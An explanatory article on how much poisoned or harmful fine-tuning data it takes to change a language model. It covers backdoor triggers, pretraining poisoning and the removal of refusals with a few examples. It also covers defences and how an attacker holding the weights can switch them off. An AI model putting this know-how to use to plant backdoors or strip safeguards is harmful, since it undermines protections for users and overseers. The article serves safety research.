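# Does earlier training protect a language model from manipulation by later training data?

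## What would it mean for earlier training to protect a model from later data?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. It gets most of its knowledge from a long stage of training on a very large body of writing. Its developers then train it on far less data to behave as an assistant. Some of the training data comes from people the developers do not know, including web writers, contractors and users. Anyone who downloads a model with open weights, or pays for a fine-tuning service, can also train it further on their own examples. Researchers have spent several years measuring how much bad data it takes to change such a model. They disagree about whether the long first stage makes the model harder or easier to change in this way.

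### How training works

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for each token that might come next. The model's weights are the numbers that determine this computation, and a current model has billions of them.

Training adjusts the weights in small steps. At each step a program runs the model on a batch of text and works out the loss, a number for how badly the model predicted it. For one token the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that in fact came next. The loss is close to zero if the model was nearly certain of that token, and large if the model had all but ruled it out. The program then computes the gradient, which records for every weight how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly, and shifts all the weights a short way in the direction that lowers the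 loss:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate controls the size of each step. Optimisers used in practice rescale the gradient first, but the learning rate still scales the result. *WildTrace* (2026), an evaluation of methods for detecting which texts a model has trained on, includes a 7-billion-parameter model from the open Olmo 3 family. That model's learning rate was 0.00008 while it learned from example answers and 0.000001 in the later stages of its training.

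Those stages come in a fairly standard order. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes pretraining the largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing. This stage used most of the computing power and supplied most of the model's knowledge. Midtraining then continued the same next-token prediction on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text, while the learning rate fell to a tenth of its peak. The term "midtraining" has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and posttraining, normally shorter than pretraining and longer than posttraining.

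Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. It usually combines supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations of good answers, preference training on pairs of answers where one is better than the other, and reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks and training makes successful behaviour more likely. The K2-Horizon flagship went through reinforcement learning first, then supervised fine-tuning on 330 billion tokens. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published post-training recipe, puts supervised fine-tuning first and uses 9.01 million examples, or 44.5 billion tokens.

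People usually fine-tune a finished model on a much smaller scale, using one of two methods. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights. Low-rank adaptation, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced, freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. For GPT-3, this reduces the number of trained weights by a factor of up to 10,000.

### Two opposed expectations

One might expect the amount of earlier training to protect a model, since a little more text should hardly affect knowledge built up from so much. For example, if an attacker fine-tunes the K2-Horizon flagship on 5,000 examples of 500 tokens each, that is 2.5 million tokens, or about one for every seven million in its pretraining and midtraining.

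Some developers hope for a similar steadiness from values. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, warns that values imposed from outside are likely to be brittle. It says that values a model has examined and endorsed would be more robust, and "can act like a keel that keeps us steady". The document does not measure this effect.

A high ratio of old data to new is also weaker evidence of protection than it seems. The update rule above has no term for the amount of earlier text, so earlier training can affect later learning only through the weights it produced. Those weights may make new learning faster or slower.

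There is good evidence that pretraining can make a model faster to adapt to a new task. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) measures how much information it takes to adapt a pretrained model to a task. The measure is the length in bits of the shortest program found that reaches a given score using the model's weights. Such a program might contain a prompt, a few compressed training examples, or a set of LoRA weights. Before adaptation, the three base models tested solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3's score to 72.2%. The tasks were harmless, and bad behaviour may take more information to produce. But the measure can also be applied to harmful tasks, and the paper proposes using it to gauge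 how far releasing a model's weights eases access to unsafe abilities.

In an earlier experiment that did use harmful data, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on sets of 5,000 examples, at most 2% of them harmful (*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*). Larger models generally learned the harmful behaviour faster, though the trend was probably reversed in the Gemma 2 family.

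Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that a larger model trains on more clean data, which could dilute the poison, but also learns from fewer examples. In their pretraining runs, 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to work at every model size. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of open problems, cites an older study in which larger models were more vulnerable to poison aimed at a particular task but less vulnerable to poison meant to work on any input. Those two findings can both be true, because how easily a model is changed can depend on what the attacker is trying to change.

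### What an attacker might change, and by what route

An attacker might target a model's abilities, factual beliefs, refusals or broader values. Abilities include writing code and translating French. "Belief" is shorthand for what the model consistently states or assumes to be true when people ask in different ways. Refusals are the habit of declining certain requests, such as requests for help with a weapon. Broader values are dispositions that show up across many unrelated situations, such as honesty or regard for the person the model is talking to.

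In practice, a model can lose its refusals and keep its abilities. Someone who removes the refusals, which can take only a few examples, normally wants this, since a model that answers every dangerous question with nonsense is no use to them. Bowen and colleagues therefore used a harmfulness score that counts how specific and convincing an answer is as well as whether the model refused. Abilities and facts also come mostly from pretraining, whereas developers instil refusals largely in post-training, on a small fraction of the data. Trillions of tokens of training could well protect a model's knowledge of chemistry while doing very little to protect its refusals to share that knowledge.

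*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, draws a main distinction between attacks on training and attacks on a model already in use. Data poisoning is an attack on training in which the attacker controls part of the training data. In pretraining, the attacker does this by putting text on the public web and waiting for a developer to collect it. The attacker does not control the rest of the corpus or the training settings.

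Fine-tuning can give an attacker far more control. Someone who holds the weights can choose every example, the learning rate and the length of training, and can try again if the attack fails. An attacker who can only slip a few examples into someone else's fine-tuning dataset is still poisoning it, with the same limits. User feedback also gives an attacker less control. If a developer trains on ratings, hostile users can reward the wrong answers, but usually only answers that the model itself produced.

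Text in the conversation does not change the model's weights. This includes a user's arguments, pleas or role-play, and hidden instructions in a web page the model reads. Any resulting change in behavior lasts only while the text is in the model's context, unless the developer later trains on the transcript.

Poisoners often want to hide the change they make. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger, so ordinary testing can miss it. The usual measure of an attack is attack success rate, the share of test prompts that produce the intended behaviour. This is not enough for a backdoor, because a model that always misbehaves would score perfectly. Souly and colleagues therefore also measured how often their models behaved normally in two other cases, when the trigger was absent and when the input contained something that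 only resembled it.

### Resistance and persistence

Resistance, in its plainest form, is a count. Fix the training settings and choose a threshold τ for the attack success rate. Then

resistance = the smallest number of examples n for which attack success rate(n) ≥ τ

Researchers sometimes count training steps instead. Either way, the result depends on the settings and on τ. For example, suppose one team fine-tunes models A and B on 5,000 examples each, varying how many are harmful. A second team repeats the test on B with a higher learning rate.

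| Harmful examples | Model A | Model B | Model B, higher learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 4% | 1% | 6% |
| 25 | 12% | 2% | 20% |
| 50 | 30% | 8% | 65% |
| 100 | 55% | 60% | 96% |
| 200 | 75% | 95% | 99% |
| 400 | 85% | 99% | 99% |

A team that tests only with 50 harmful examples will report that B is more robust, 8% against 30% for A. With 200 examples, the order reverses. The ranking also depends on the threshold. At τ = 10%, A reaches the threshold by 25 examples, while B stays below it past 50. At τ = 90%, B reaches it by 200 examples, while A is still below it at 400. Settings matter too, because if the second team compares its results for B with the first team's results for A, B looks worse at every dose above zero. None of these teams has made an error, because "B is more robust than A" is neither true nor false until someone specifies the dose, the settings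 and the threshold.

Two models may behave differently before any attack, so their starting points matter too. Bowen and colleagues subtracted each model's score before fine-tuning from its score afterwards. They also reported the learning rate (0.00005), batch size (four examples), number of passes over the data (five) and use of LoRA, so others can check their comparison across model sizes.

Real results vary about as much as the invented ones. *Representation Noising* (2024) describes a defence against harmful fine-tuning that was very sensitive to its random seed, the arbitrary number that determines the random choices in a training run. At a learning rate of 0.00008, the defence held for three passes over the attack data with one seed but failed after a single pass with another. *TamperBench* (2026), a benchmark for attacks by people who hold a model's weights, notes that papers on defences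 often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside teams have found that state-of-the-art defences resist several hundred.

The choice between full fine-tuning and LoRA is one of the settings. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that the two learn equally well on small and medium datasets, but that LoRA's best learning rate is about ten times higher, so comparing them at the same rate puts at least one at a disadvantage. Even when they perform alike, they may change the model differently. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the resulting weight matrices differ markedly in structure. Resistance measured in LoRA experiments may also hold under full fine-tuning, but that needs to be tested.

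A result about training stages in one model family may not hold in another. *TamperBench* compared base models with their post-trained versions and found signs that their resistance to tampering differed, but in opposite directions for Llama 3 and Qwen3.

Persistence is how much of a learned behaviour remains after further training on other data. If an attack succeeds on 80% of prompts, and on 20% after another thousand steps of clean training, a quarter of the effect has persisted. A model with low resistance might still lose the corrupted behaviour quickly, while one that takes a lot of poisoned data to corrupt might then stay corrupted. Persistence also applies to good behaviour, such as how well refusals survive benign fine-tuning, which is fine-tuning on ordinary data with nothing harmful in it.

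A single number can be misleading here too. Souly and colleagues planted the same backdoor using several mixtures of poisoned and clean data, training each time until it worked almost perfectly. They then continued training on clean text alone. In one run, the attack success rate fell faster at first than in another, but it was higher after 3,000 steps.

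## Why might a strong prior resist new data, and why might it not?

A lot of earlier text should outweigh a little later text if the learning rule adds up evidence, as Bayes' rule does. Bayes' rule combines new data with a prior, meaning what a model already predicts and how strongly. *Information Geometry of Variational Bayes* (2025) describes a simple case, conjugate models, where the prior and the data take the same mathematical form and updating means adding one set of numbers to another.

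### A rule that counts

Suppose a program estimates how often an assistant complies with a dangerous request, and its prior is worth 10 compliances and 9,990 refusals. It predicts compliance 0.1% of the time. An attacker then adds 250 examples of compliance:

(10 + 250) / (10,000 + 250) ≈ 2.5%

The attacker would need 9,980 examples to reach 50%, and twice as many if the prior were based on twice as much evidence. Resistance would then be proportional to the amount of earlier data, which is the hopeful view of pretraining.

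Now suppose the attacker puts an unusual phrase in all 250 examples, and the program keeps a separate tally for requests that contain it. No earlier request contained the phrase, so the new tally starts with a prior worth one compliance and one refusal:

(1 + 250) / (2 + 250) ≈ 99.6%

Eight examples would have been enough for 90%. The original tally has not changed, so the program still predicts refusal whenever the phrase is absent. This is a backdoor, and the 9,990 refusals did nothing to prevent it because none of them was evidence about requests containing the phrase. Another million ordinary refusals would not help either. Something similar may partly explain why 250 poisoned documents worked at every model size in the experiments of Souly and colleagues, although their models kept no tallies.

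A completely separate tally is an extreme assumption. The program might instead count each old case as 1% of a case in the new context, which gives a prior of 0.1 compliances and 99.9 refusals. The same 250 examples then produce about 71% compliance. So even when a program learns by counting cases, protection depends on how much weight it gives the old evidence in the context the attacker has chosen.

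### Why gradient descent does not count

Language models learn by gradient descent, which has a looser connection to Bayes' rule. In *The Bayesian Learning Rule*, Khan and Rue (2021) derived it as a "crude" approximation. They represented belief about the weights as a bell curve centred on the current best guess. A full Bayesian update would narrow the curve as evidence came in, making it harder to move. To get gradient descent, they fixed the width and then replaced an average over the whole curve with the value at its centre. With the width fixed, nothing in the method reflects how much evidence supports the current guess. When they let the width change, they got a version of Newton's method, in which a running average of the loss's curvature controls the size of each step.

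A very small model shows how much difference this makes. Let it have one adjustable number, the logit z, and let the probability of compliance be p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A logit of zero means 50%, and each unit below zero divides the odds of compliance by about 2.7. The attacker trains on one compliant answer again and again. The loss is −log p, so each step raises z by the learning rate η times (1 − p). If the steps are small enough to treat as continuous,

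dz/dt = η / (1 + e^z)

and integrating from a starting logit z₀ to a final logit z₁ gives the number of steps t:

ηt = (z₁ − z₀) + (e^(z₁) − e^(z₀))

With η = 0.1, moving from a probability of 0.001 (z₀ = −6.9) to 0.5 takes (6.9 + 1.0)/0.1, or about 79 steps. Starting from a probability of one in a million takes about 148 steps. The table compares this with the counting rule, for a prior that contains a single compliance.

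| Starting probability | Examples needed to reach 50% by counting | Gradient steps needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 8 | 31 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 998 | 79 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 999,998 | 148 |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 999,999,998 | 217 |

Making compliance a thousand times less likely adds only about 69 training steps to the attack. Protection grows with the logarithm of the prior odds because the examples the model finds least likely produce the largest gradients. When the probability of compliance is 0.001, a step moves the logit by almost the maximum of 0.1, while at 0.99 it moves the logit by 0.001. Going from 50% to 99% therefore takes 1,026 steps, about thirteen times as many as going from 0.1% to 50%.

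The same slowdown affects the developer who first trains the refusals. If the logit starts at zero and the developer trains on refusals for 1,000 steps, the attacker needs about 56 steps to bring the refusal probability back to 50%. If the developer trains for a million steps, a thousand times as many, the attacker needs about 125, a little over twice as many.

*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) proves a more general result about linear classifiers trained with this kind of loss. If the classes are perfectly separable, no finite set of weights minimises the loss. The weights grow without limit, and for almost all datasets their direction approaches its final value at a rate of only 1/log t. The paper also notes that other optimisers, such as Adam, behave differently. In the example of the million refusals, an optimiser that scales up small gradients would have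 pushed the logit further down with the same data, so the attacker would have had to raise it further. The logarithmic relationship in the table depends less on the optimiser. If every step moved the logit by the full 0.1, the attacker would still need only 69 steps from one in a thousand and 138 from one in a million.

### What a single logit leaves out

Modeling refusal as a single logit has some support, even though a real answer contains many tokens. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which studies how to stop models refusing harmless requests, cites earlier work showing that the first generated token largely determines whether an answer is safe. Its own analysis of fine-tuning focuses on that token.

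The toy model's most important omission is the other data in the batch. Its attacker trains on compliance alone, as someone with the weights can choose to do. Suppose instead that training shuffles the 250 compliances in with the original 10,000 examples and keeps going through the whole set. Refusals now push the logit down as compliances push it up, and the two balance when p equals the share of compliances, which is 260 out of 10,250, or 2.5%, the same answer as counting. Gradient descent can therefore give weight to old evidence as long as that evidence is still in the training data. This gives a developer who pretrains on a poisoned corpus some protection that a released model does not have, though only in the contexts where the clean examples appear.

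The toy model also leaves out regularisation, which is any extra term in the loss that discourages some kinds of change. One form protects old behaviour by penalising differences between the new model's predictions and the old model's. Weight decay, a common form, does not specifically protect old behaviour, because it pulls weights towards zero. Researchers who study elasticity, the tendency of a fine-tuned model to return towards its pretrained behaviour, also argue that the relative sizes of the datasets matter in a way that this toy model cannot show.

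Finally, a real network uses the same weights for many prompts. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, breaks down how one training step on one example changes the model's prediction on another. The change in the log-probabilities is approximately the learning rate multiplied by three factors. The first is the prediction gap, which is how far the model's output was from the training answer (1 − p in the toy model). The second is the similarity, which measures how similarly the network treats the two inputs and is calculated from the gradients of its outputs. The third is a normalisation factor, which accounts for the probabilities having to add up to one.

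Similarity plays roughly the same role as the 1% weighting in the counting program. If two dangerous requests are highly similar in this sense, training the model to answer one also makes it more likely to answer the other, with no further training by the attacker. If adding a strange phrase makes a request dissimilar from ordinary ones, the model can learn to comply with requests that contain the phrase while its behavior on other requests changes very little.

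Because a model's weights are shared, overriding a strong prior can also damage its other abilities. Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, looked for tokens where the model strongly predicted one continuation but the training data contained another. One of their illustrations is a model that predicts "ball" where the data has "truncated icosahedron". In fine-tuning runs on models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, they found that these "confident conflicts" produced especially large gradients. Leaving out tokens in the lowest 15% for both probability and the model's uncertainty nearly eliminated the loss of general abilities.

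Large gradients at the output probably do not explain all of this. For two training tokens that the model considers equally unlikely, the softmax formula implies that the gradient with respect to the logits is only about 1.4 times as long when one other token has nearly all the probability as when thousands of other tokens share it. Much of the damage presumably depends on which shared weights the update changes.

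A developer can reduce the influence of such tokens by scaling each token's loss by the model's uncertainty, as Diao and colleagues do. *InfoSFT* (2026) reports less forgetting from a rule that gives more weight to tokens of medium probability. These experiments used ordinary tasks such as mathematics, code and medicine, with no attacker choosing the data, so it is unclear whether a fine-tuning service could use the same approach to weaken the effect of examples that contradict a confident refusal. An attacker who runs the training can avoid these methods by keeping the standard loss.

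### How pretraining might lower resistance

In the arguments so far, the prior is at worst a weak obstacle to an attacker. Pretraining may also help the attacker, because it lets a model learn almost anything from less data.

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured this saving for computer code. They trained some models on Python alone and others on ordinary English text followed by Python, then asked how much extra Python the first kind would have needed to match the second. They called this quantity the effective data transferred, D_T. When Python was scarce, it fitted a simple formula:

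D_T = k × (D_F)^α × N^β

D_F is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning, and N is the number of parameters in the model. For transfer from text to Python, k was 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38. For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, the formula gives about 140 million characters, so pretraining was worth roughly 470 times the fine-tuning data. In Hernandez and colleagues' own plot, the figure for this case is nearer 1,000, so the formula is only a rough fit.

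Under the formula, the advantage is greatest when there is little new data, as is usually the case for a poisoner. Ten times as much Python multiplies D_T by only 1.5, while a model ten times as large multiplies it by 2.4. Pretraining on related data helps more. When half of the pretraining data was code in other languages, the fitted values imply a multiplier of about 1,800 for the same small model. By analogy, a base model already trained on a lot of text resembling the attacker's target behaviour might need fewer examples to adopt it, but this experiment did not test harmful behaviour.

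Hernandez and colleagues found one case where pretraining hurt performance. Very small models given a lot of Python data did better when trained from scratch, and pretrained ones failed to catch up even with 10 or 100 times the data that a fresh model needed to get close to its best. They called this "ossification" and suggested that a prior can become counterproductive if it is too strong. This is evidence that a prior can resist new data, but that resistance is of little use against an attack that uses little data, since it appeared in small models with abundant new data. They also acknowledged that better training settings might have removed the effect.

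These models are now old, but later work has reached the same broad conclusion. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) fitted a different equation to a 2.8-billion-parameter model:

loss = (A × p^(−α) + G) × f^(−β) + E

Here p is the amount of pretraining data, f the amount of fine-tuning data and E the lowest loss possible. The constants differ from those in the earlier formula. More pretraining lowers the loss at any given amount of fine-tuning, but only until the term G, the "transfer gap", dominates. After that, further pretraining on the same kind of text barely lowers the loss on the new task. If learning harmful behaviour followed the same curve, longer pretraining would first reduce resistance and then stop affecting it.

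*How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (2026) fitted the original form to models of heart signals. Pretraining reduced the data needed for all six tasks, but the constants were very different from those for Python. For three of the tasks, the exponent on fine-tuning data was between 1.78 and 2.59. An exponent above one means that the multiplier grows as new data is added, the opposite of what happened with Python. It would therefore be unwise to use Hernandez and colleagues' numbers to calculate how many harmful examples a current language model can withstand. *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale* (2026) offers theoretical support for the general direction of the effect, giving conditions under which more pretraining data reduces the number of examples a new task requires.

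A second line of work measures how many numbers training must adjust for a model to learn a task. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, froze a pretrained model and let training adjust only d numbers, which a fixed random projection spread across all the weights. They then looked for the smallest d that achieved 90% of the score from ordinary fine-tuning, which is called the intrinsic dimension of the task for that model. RoBERTa-Large, a language model with hundreds of millions of parameters, needed about 207 numbers to learn to judge whether two sentences were paraphrases, while the smaller BERT-Base needed 1,608.

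They also trained a RoBERTa-Base model from scratch and repeated the measurement every 10,000 updates. The intrinsic dimension of the test tasks fell steadily during pretraining, although the model never saw those tasks in that time. Across a range of published models, larger ones tended to have lower intrinsic dimension. Vergara-Browne and colleagues later found something similar when they showed that a few hundred bytes can adapt a modern base model to mathematics problems.

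This suggests that an attacker might need only a small change to the weights, but that is not the same as needing only a small dataset. The paraphrase task had about 3,700 training examples, and the experiment did not measure how few would be enough. The number of trainable parameters needed also depends on the training data. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026), which uses the size of a LoRA update instead of random projections, found that the same kind of reasoning task takes fewer trainable parameters when the examples include effective step-by-step solutions. Well-written attack data might lower resistance in the same way.

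Long pretraining may also make a model's abilities more fragile. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that extending pretraining can leave a model performing worse after instruction tuning. It attributes this to "progressive sensitivity", meaning that the longer the pretraining, the more a later update of the same kind damages what the model has learned. The finding concerns damage to existing abilities, and the paper does not show that attackers can install new behaviour more easily. But it counts against the expectation that more pretraining is enough to make a model resist change.

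### Adding a memory of past evidence

A developer can put back the record of evidence that gradient descent leaves out. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, for networks that learn task A and then task B. They started from Bayes' rule, which turns the conclusions from A into the prior for B:

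log p(θ | A, B) = log p(B | θ) + log p(θ | A) − log p(B)

θ stands for all of the weights. The term log p(θ | A) contains everything the network should remember from task A, but it is far too complicated to compute. Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximated it with a bell curve centred on θ*, the weights at the end of task A, and gave each weight its own width. Training on B then minimises

loss on B + Σᵢ (λ/2) × Fᵢ × (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

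They compare the penalty to a spring that pulls each weight back towards its old value. λ sets the overall importance of the old task, and Fᵢ, the Fisher information, sets the stiffness of each spring. Fᵢ is estimated by averaging the squared gradient of the log-probability with respect to weight i over examples from task A. *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) describes the result as the sensitivity of the model's likelihood to each parameter. The more a weight affects the old predictions, the stiffer its spring, so weights that hardly affect them can move almost freely.

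Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalizes changes to a network's weights, with larger penalties for weights that matter more to earlier tasks. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested it on a network trained to classify handwritten digits, then retrained on versions of the same images with the pixels rearranged. Without a penalty, the network forgot the earlier versions. An equal penalty on every weight preserved much of the first task but left the network too little freedom to learn the second, while EWC let it retain the first and learn the second.

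The bell curve is an approximation, and for a confident refusal it can be a poor one. In the one-logit model, each old example contributes Fisher information of p(1 − p), which is almost zero when the model is nearly certain. The 10,000 old examples from the counting case, with compliance at 0.1%, therefore give a total of only about 10. If we add the 250 new compliances, set λ to 1 and minimise the total loss, compliance settles at about 69%, whereas exact counting gave 2.5%. The curve describes the old evidence well near the old logit but penalises large moves away from it far too weakly. Raising λ to about 7.5 would give the right answer here, but a developer with a real network would have no exact answer to tune λ against. Kirkpatrick and colleagues found a related problem when they disturbed weights that their Fisher estimates marked as irrelevant and the network's game scores still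 fell.

In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) use Fisher information to explain why even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. They assume that safe behaviour depends mainly on a few directions in weight space, those with the highest Fisher information. A random update should almost always move the weights very little along these directions. If there are 1,000 of them in a model with 7 billion weights, they account for an average of one seven-millionth of the update's squared length. But fine-tuning updates are not random. Springer and colleagues prove that if the curvature of the new task's loss bends the path of training towards these directions, the distance moved along them grows at least with the square of training time. The harm grows with the square of that distance, and therefore with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the training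 time causes sixteen times as much harm, at least early on.

That proof assumes an idealised starting model that is already optimal for each safe behaviour. It also assumes that the bending occurs, and a model in which the effect was tiny might stay safe for a long time. Springer and colleagues criticise defences that check only whether an update initially points away from the sensitive directions. A penalty like EWC's should do better, provided its Fisher estimates are right, because it penalises drift throughout training.

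Evidence from language models is mixed. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 to refuse dangerous requests and then fine-tuned it on harmless tasks. After ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics problems, the model gave unsafe answers to 66.0% of harmful prompts. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) reduced this to 44.8%. On a programming task, EWC reduced the figure from 46.4% to 8.7%, but the model's programming score also fell, from 20.7% to 8.5%, so EWC had largely prevented it from learning the task.

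Keeping some of the old evidence worked better than summarising it. One method that Alssum and colleagues tested, dark experience replay, stores a few hundred safety examples with the original model's logits on them, and penalises departures from those logits during fine-tuning. Unsafe answers fell to 0.5% on both tasks, with a loss of less than three points in mathematics and less than two in programming. When 30% of the mathematics dataset was harmful, 4.8% of answers were unsafe, against 84.8% for ordinary fine-tuning. The protected mathematics model was also more likely to refuse safe prompts that looked dangerous. In tests with 10% harmful data, it refused 14.4% of them, against 1.3% without protection.

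These defenses assume that a provider runs the fine-tuning and the user supplies only the data. The penalty for moving weights away from their earlier values and the stored safety examples are both part of the training program, not the released weights. An attacker who downloads the model can therefore set the penalty's strength, λ, to zero, leave out the safety examples and train on any data.

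## How much data does it take to undo safety training?

In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that an attacker who can train a model could remove its refusals with as few as ten harmful examples, according to *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026). Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a public dataset of ordinary instructions and answers, also made models refuse less often, though the effect was weaker. The same year, Lermen and colleagues used LoRA to undo the safety training of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model for less than $200.

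In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of that model on 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs from Qi's team. The share of unsafe answers rose from 0% to 75%.

Later models have not been much more resistant. *RefusalGuard* (2026), which proposes a defence, reports that training the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on ten harmful examples raised attack success above 70% on three benchmarks. Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters lost their refusals in much the same way.

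In February 2026, Microsoft reported that training on a single prompt had weakened the safeguards of 15 open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. The prompt was fairly mild, but the models became more permissive about unrelated kinds of harm. The 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS became more permissive in every category of the benchmark. The training used more than one example, however, because it was reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote several answers to the prompt in each round and was trained on all of them. Microsoft's announcement gives no before-and-after rates, so it is hard to tell how much each model's safeguards weakened.

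### Training on harmless data

Results for harmless data are less consistent. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, 2026) fine-tuned three open models on Dolly, another public set of ordinary instructions. They gave the models harmful requests and graded the answers with StrongREJECT, which runs from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a full and useful harmful answer.

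| Model | Average harmfulness before | Average harmfulness after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.026 | 0.300 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.088 | 0.204 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.095 | 0.224 |

The "before" scores come from a separate test of the same models on requests from the same benchmark.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. In safety-trained models from several families, fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples raised the attack success rate from close to zero to as much as 85.7%.

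Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models on five harmless datasets and measured harmfulness after each of five passes over the data. Harmfulness generally rose in the first pass or two and then fell. Both 8-billion-parameter models ended about as harmful as they had started, and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model ended safer. Only the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, was more harmful on average at the end.

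Timing may explain part of the disagreement. Orgad and colleagues trained for a single pass, and harmfulness tended to be high at that stage in Vishnubhotla and colleagues' runs. Guo and colleagues also measured the collapse early, after 100 examples. Their own safety training may have been less thorough than a large developer's.

Some reported losses of safety may also be measurement errors. After Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on multiple-choice science questions, it answered dangerous requests with single letters. Llama Guard, a model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe, marked many of these answers as unsafe. StrongREJECT should be less prone to this mistake because it gives low scores to answers with no usable content.

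### Why so little is enough

Safety training seems to act mainly on the first few tokens of a reply. Suppose it cuts the probability that an answer to a dangerous request opens with a compliant word from 0.5 to 0.001, but barely changes the probabilities of the words that would follow. A compliant answer becomes about 500 times less likely, almost entirely because of that one prediction. An attacker only needs to reverse that prediction, and because compliant answers tend to open in similar ways, each harmful training example helps reverse it. In the one-logit model of the previous section, the reversal took tens of steps.

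An experiment by Guo and colleagues supports this account. They took models that no longer refused dangerous requests and started each reply with a fixed refusal-style opening. This cut attack success by 50% without changing the weights. The opening contains no information about which requests are dangerous, so the models must still have had much of what they needed to refuse.

Refusal also seems to depend on a small part of the model's internal state. As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A direction is a fixed weighted combination of these numbers, so every prompt has a high or low value along it. Arditi and colleagues (2024), whose work Orgad and colleagues build on, found that a single direction controls whether a model refuses. If one direction controls refusal, a small change to the model's weights can be enough to disrupt it.

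Guo and colleagues looked for a similar concentration in the weights using Fisher information, as elastic weight consolidation does. In a model without safety training, the leading direction in each block of weights accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity of refusals to small weight changes, compared with 27% for science questions. They then gave the model safety training and fine-tuned it on 100 harmless examples. In one part of the last layer, the sensitivity of refusals rose 11.2-fold. In a parallel test with science questions, sensitivity rose 1.2-fold and accuracy fell by only about 10%.

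The knowledge needed to recognise harm remains after fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues applied the model's final read-out step to the activations of earlier layers, to see which word each layer would predict. After fine-tuning, the signal for refusal still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for compliance grew sooner and ended higher. When they copied activations between the safe and the damaged model, the last layer had the most influence on which signal ended up stronger. *DataShield* (2026), a study of how to filter fine-tuning data, similarly found that after Llama 3 8B was fine-tuned on harmless data, its activations still clearly separated harmful requests from harmless ones, although it had become more likely to comply.

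The model also still has the knowledge from pretraining that it needs to answer harmful requests, so the attacker does not have to teach it chemistry or programming. Elasticity, the tendency to return towards pretrained behaviour, may help the attacker too.

### A separate mechanism for harmful answers

On this account, refusal is like a gate in front of abilities that safety training has left alone. The main experiment of Orgad and colleagues suggests that this is only partly true. They looked for weights that a model needs for writing harmful answers but not for ordinary tasks. For each weight W they computed

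score = W × ∂L/∂W

where L is the loss on a set of harmful answers. Setting a weight to zero changes L by roughly minus this score, so a strongly negative score marks a weight that helps the model produce those answers. Orgad and colleagues set such weights to zero unless they also mattered for ordinary instructions.

The weights involved made up between 0.0005% and 0.001% of the total, or about 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. Without them, the models produced far less harmful content, even when the researchers had disabled refusals. Removing weights found using only requests for malware also reduced hate speech and instructions for violence. The models could still recognise a harmful request and explain what was wrong with it. But they followed instructions less well and refused more harmless requests, including some for financial advice.

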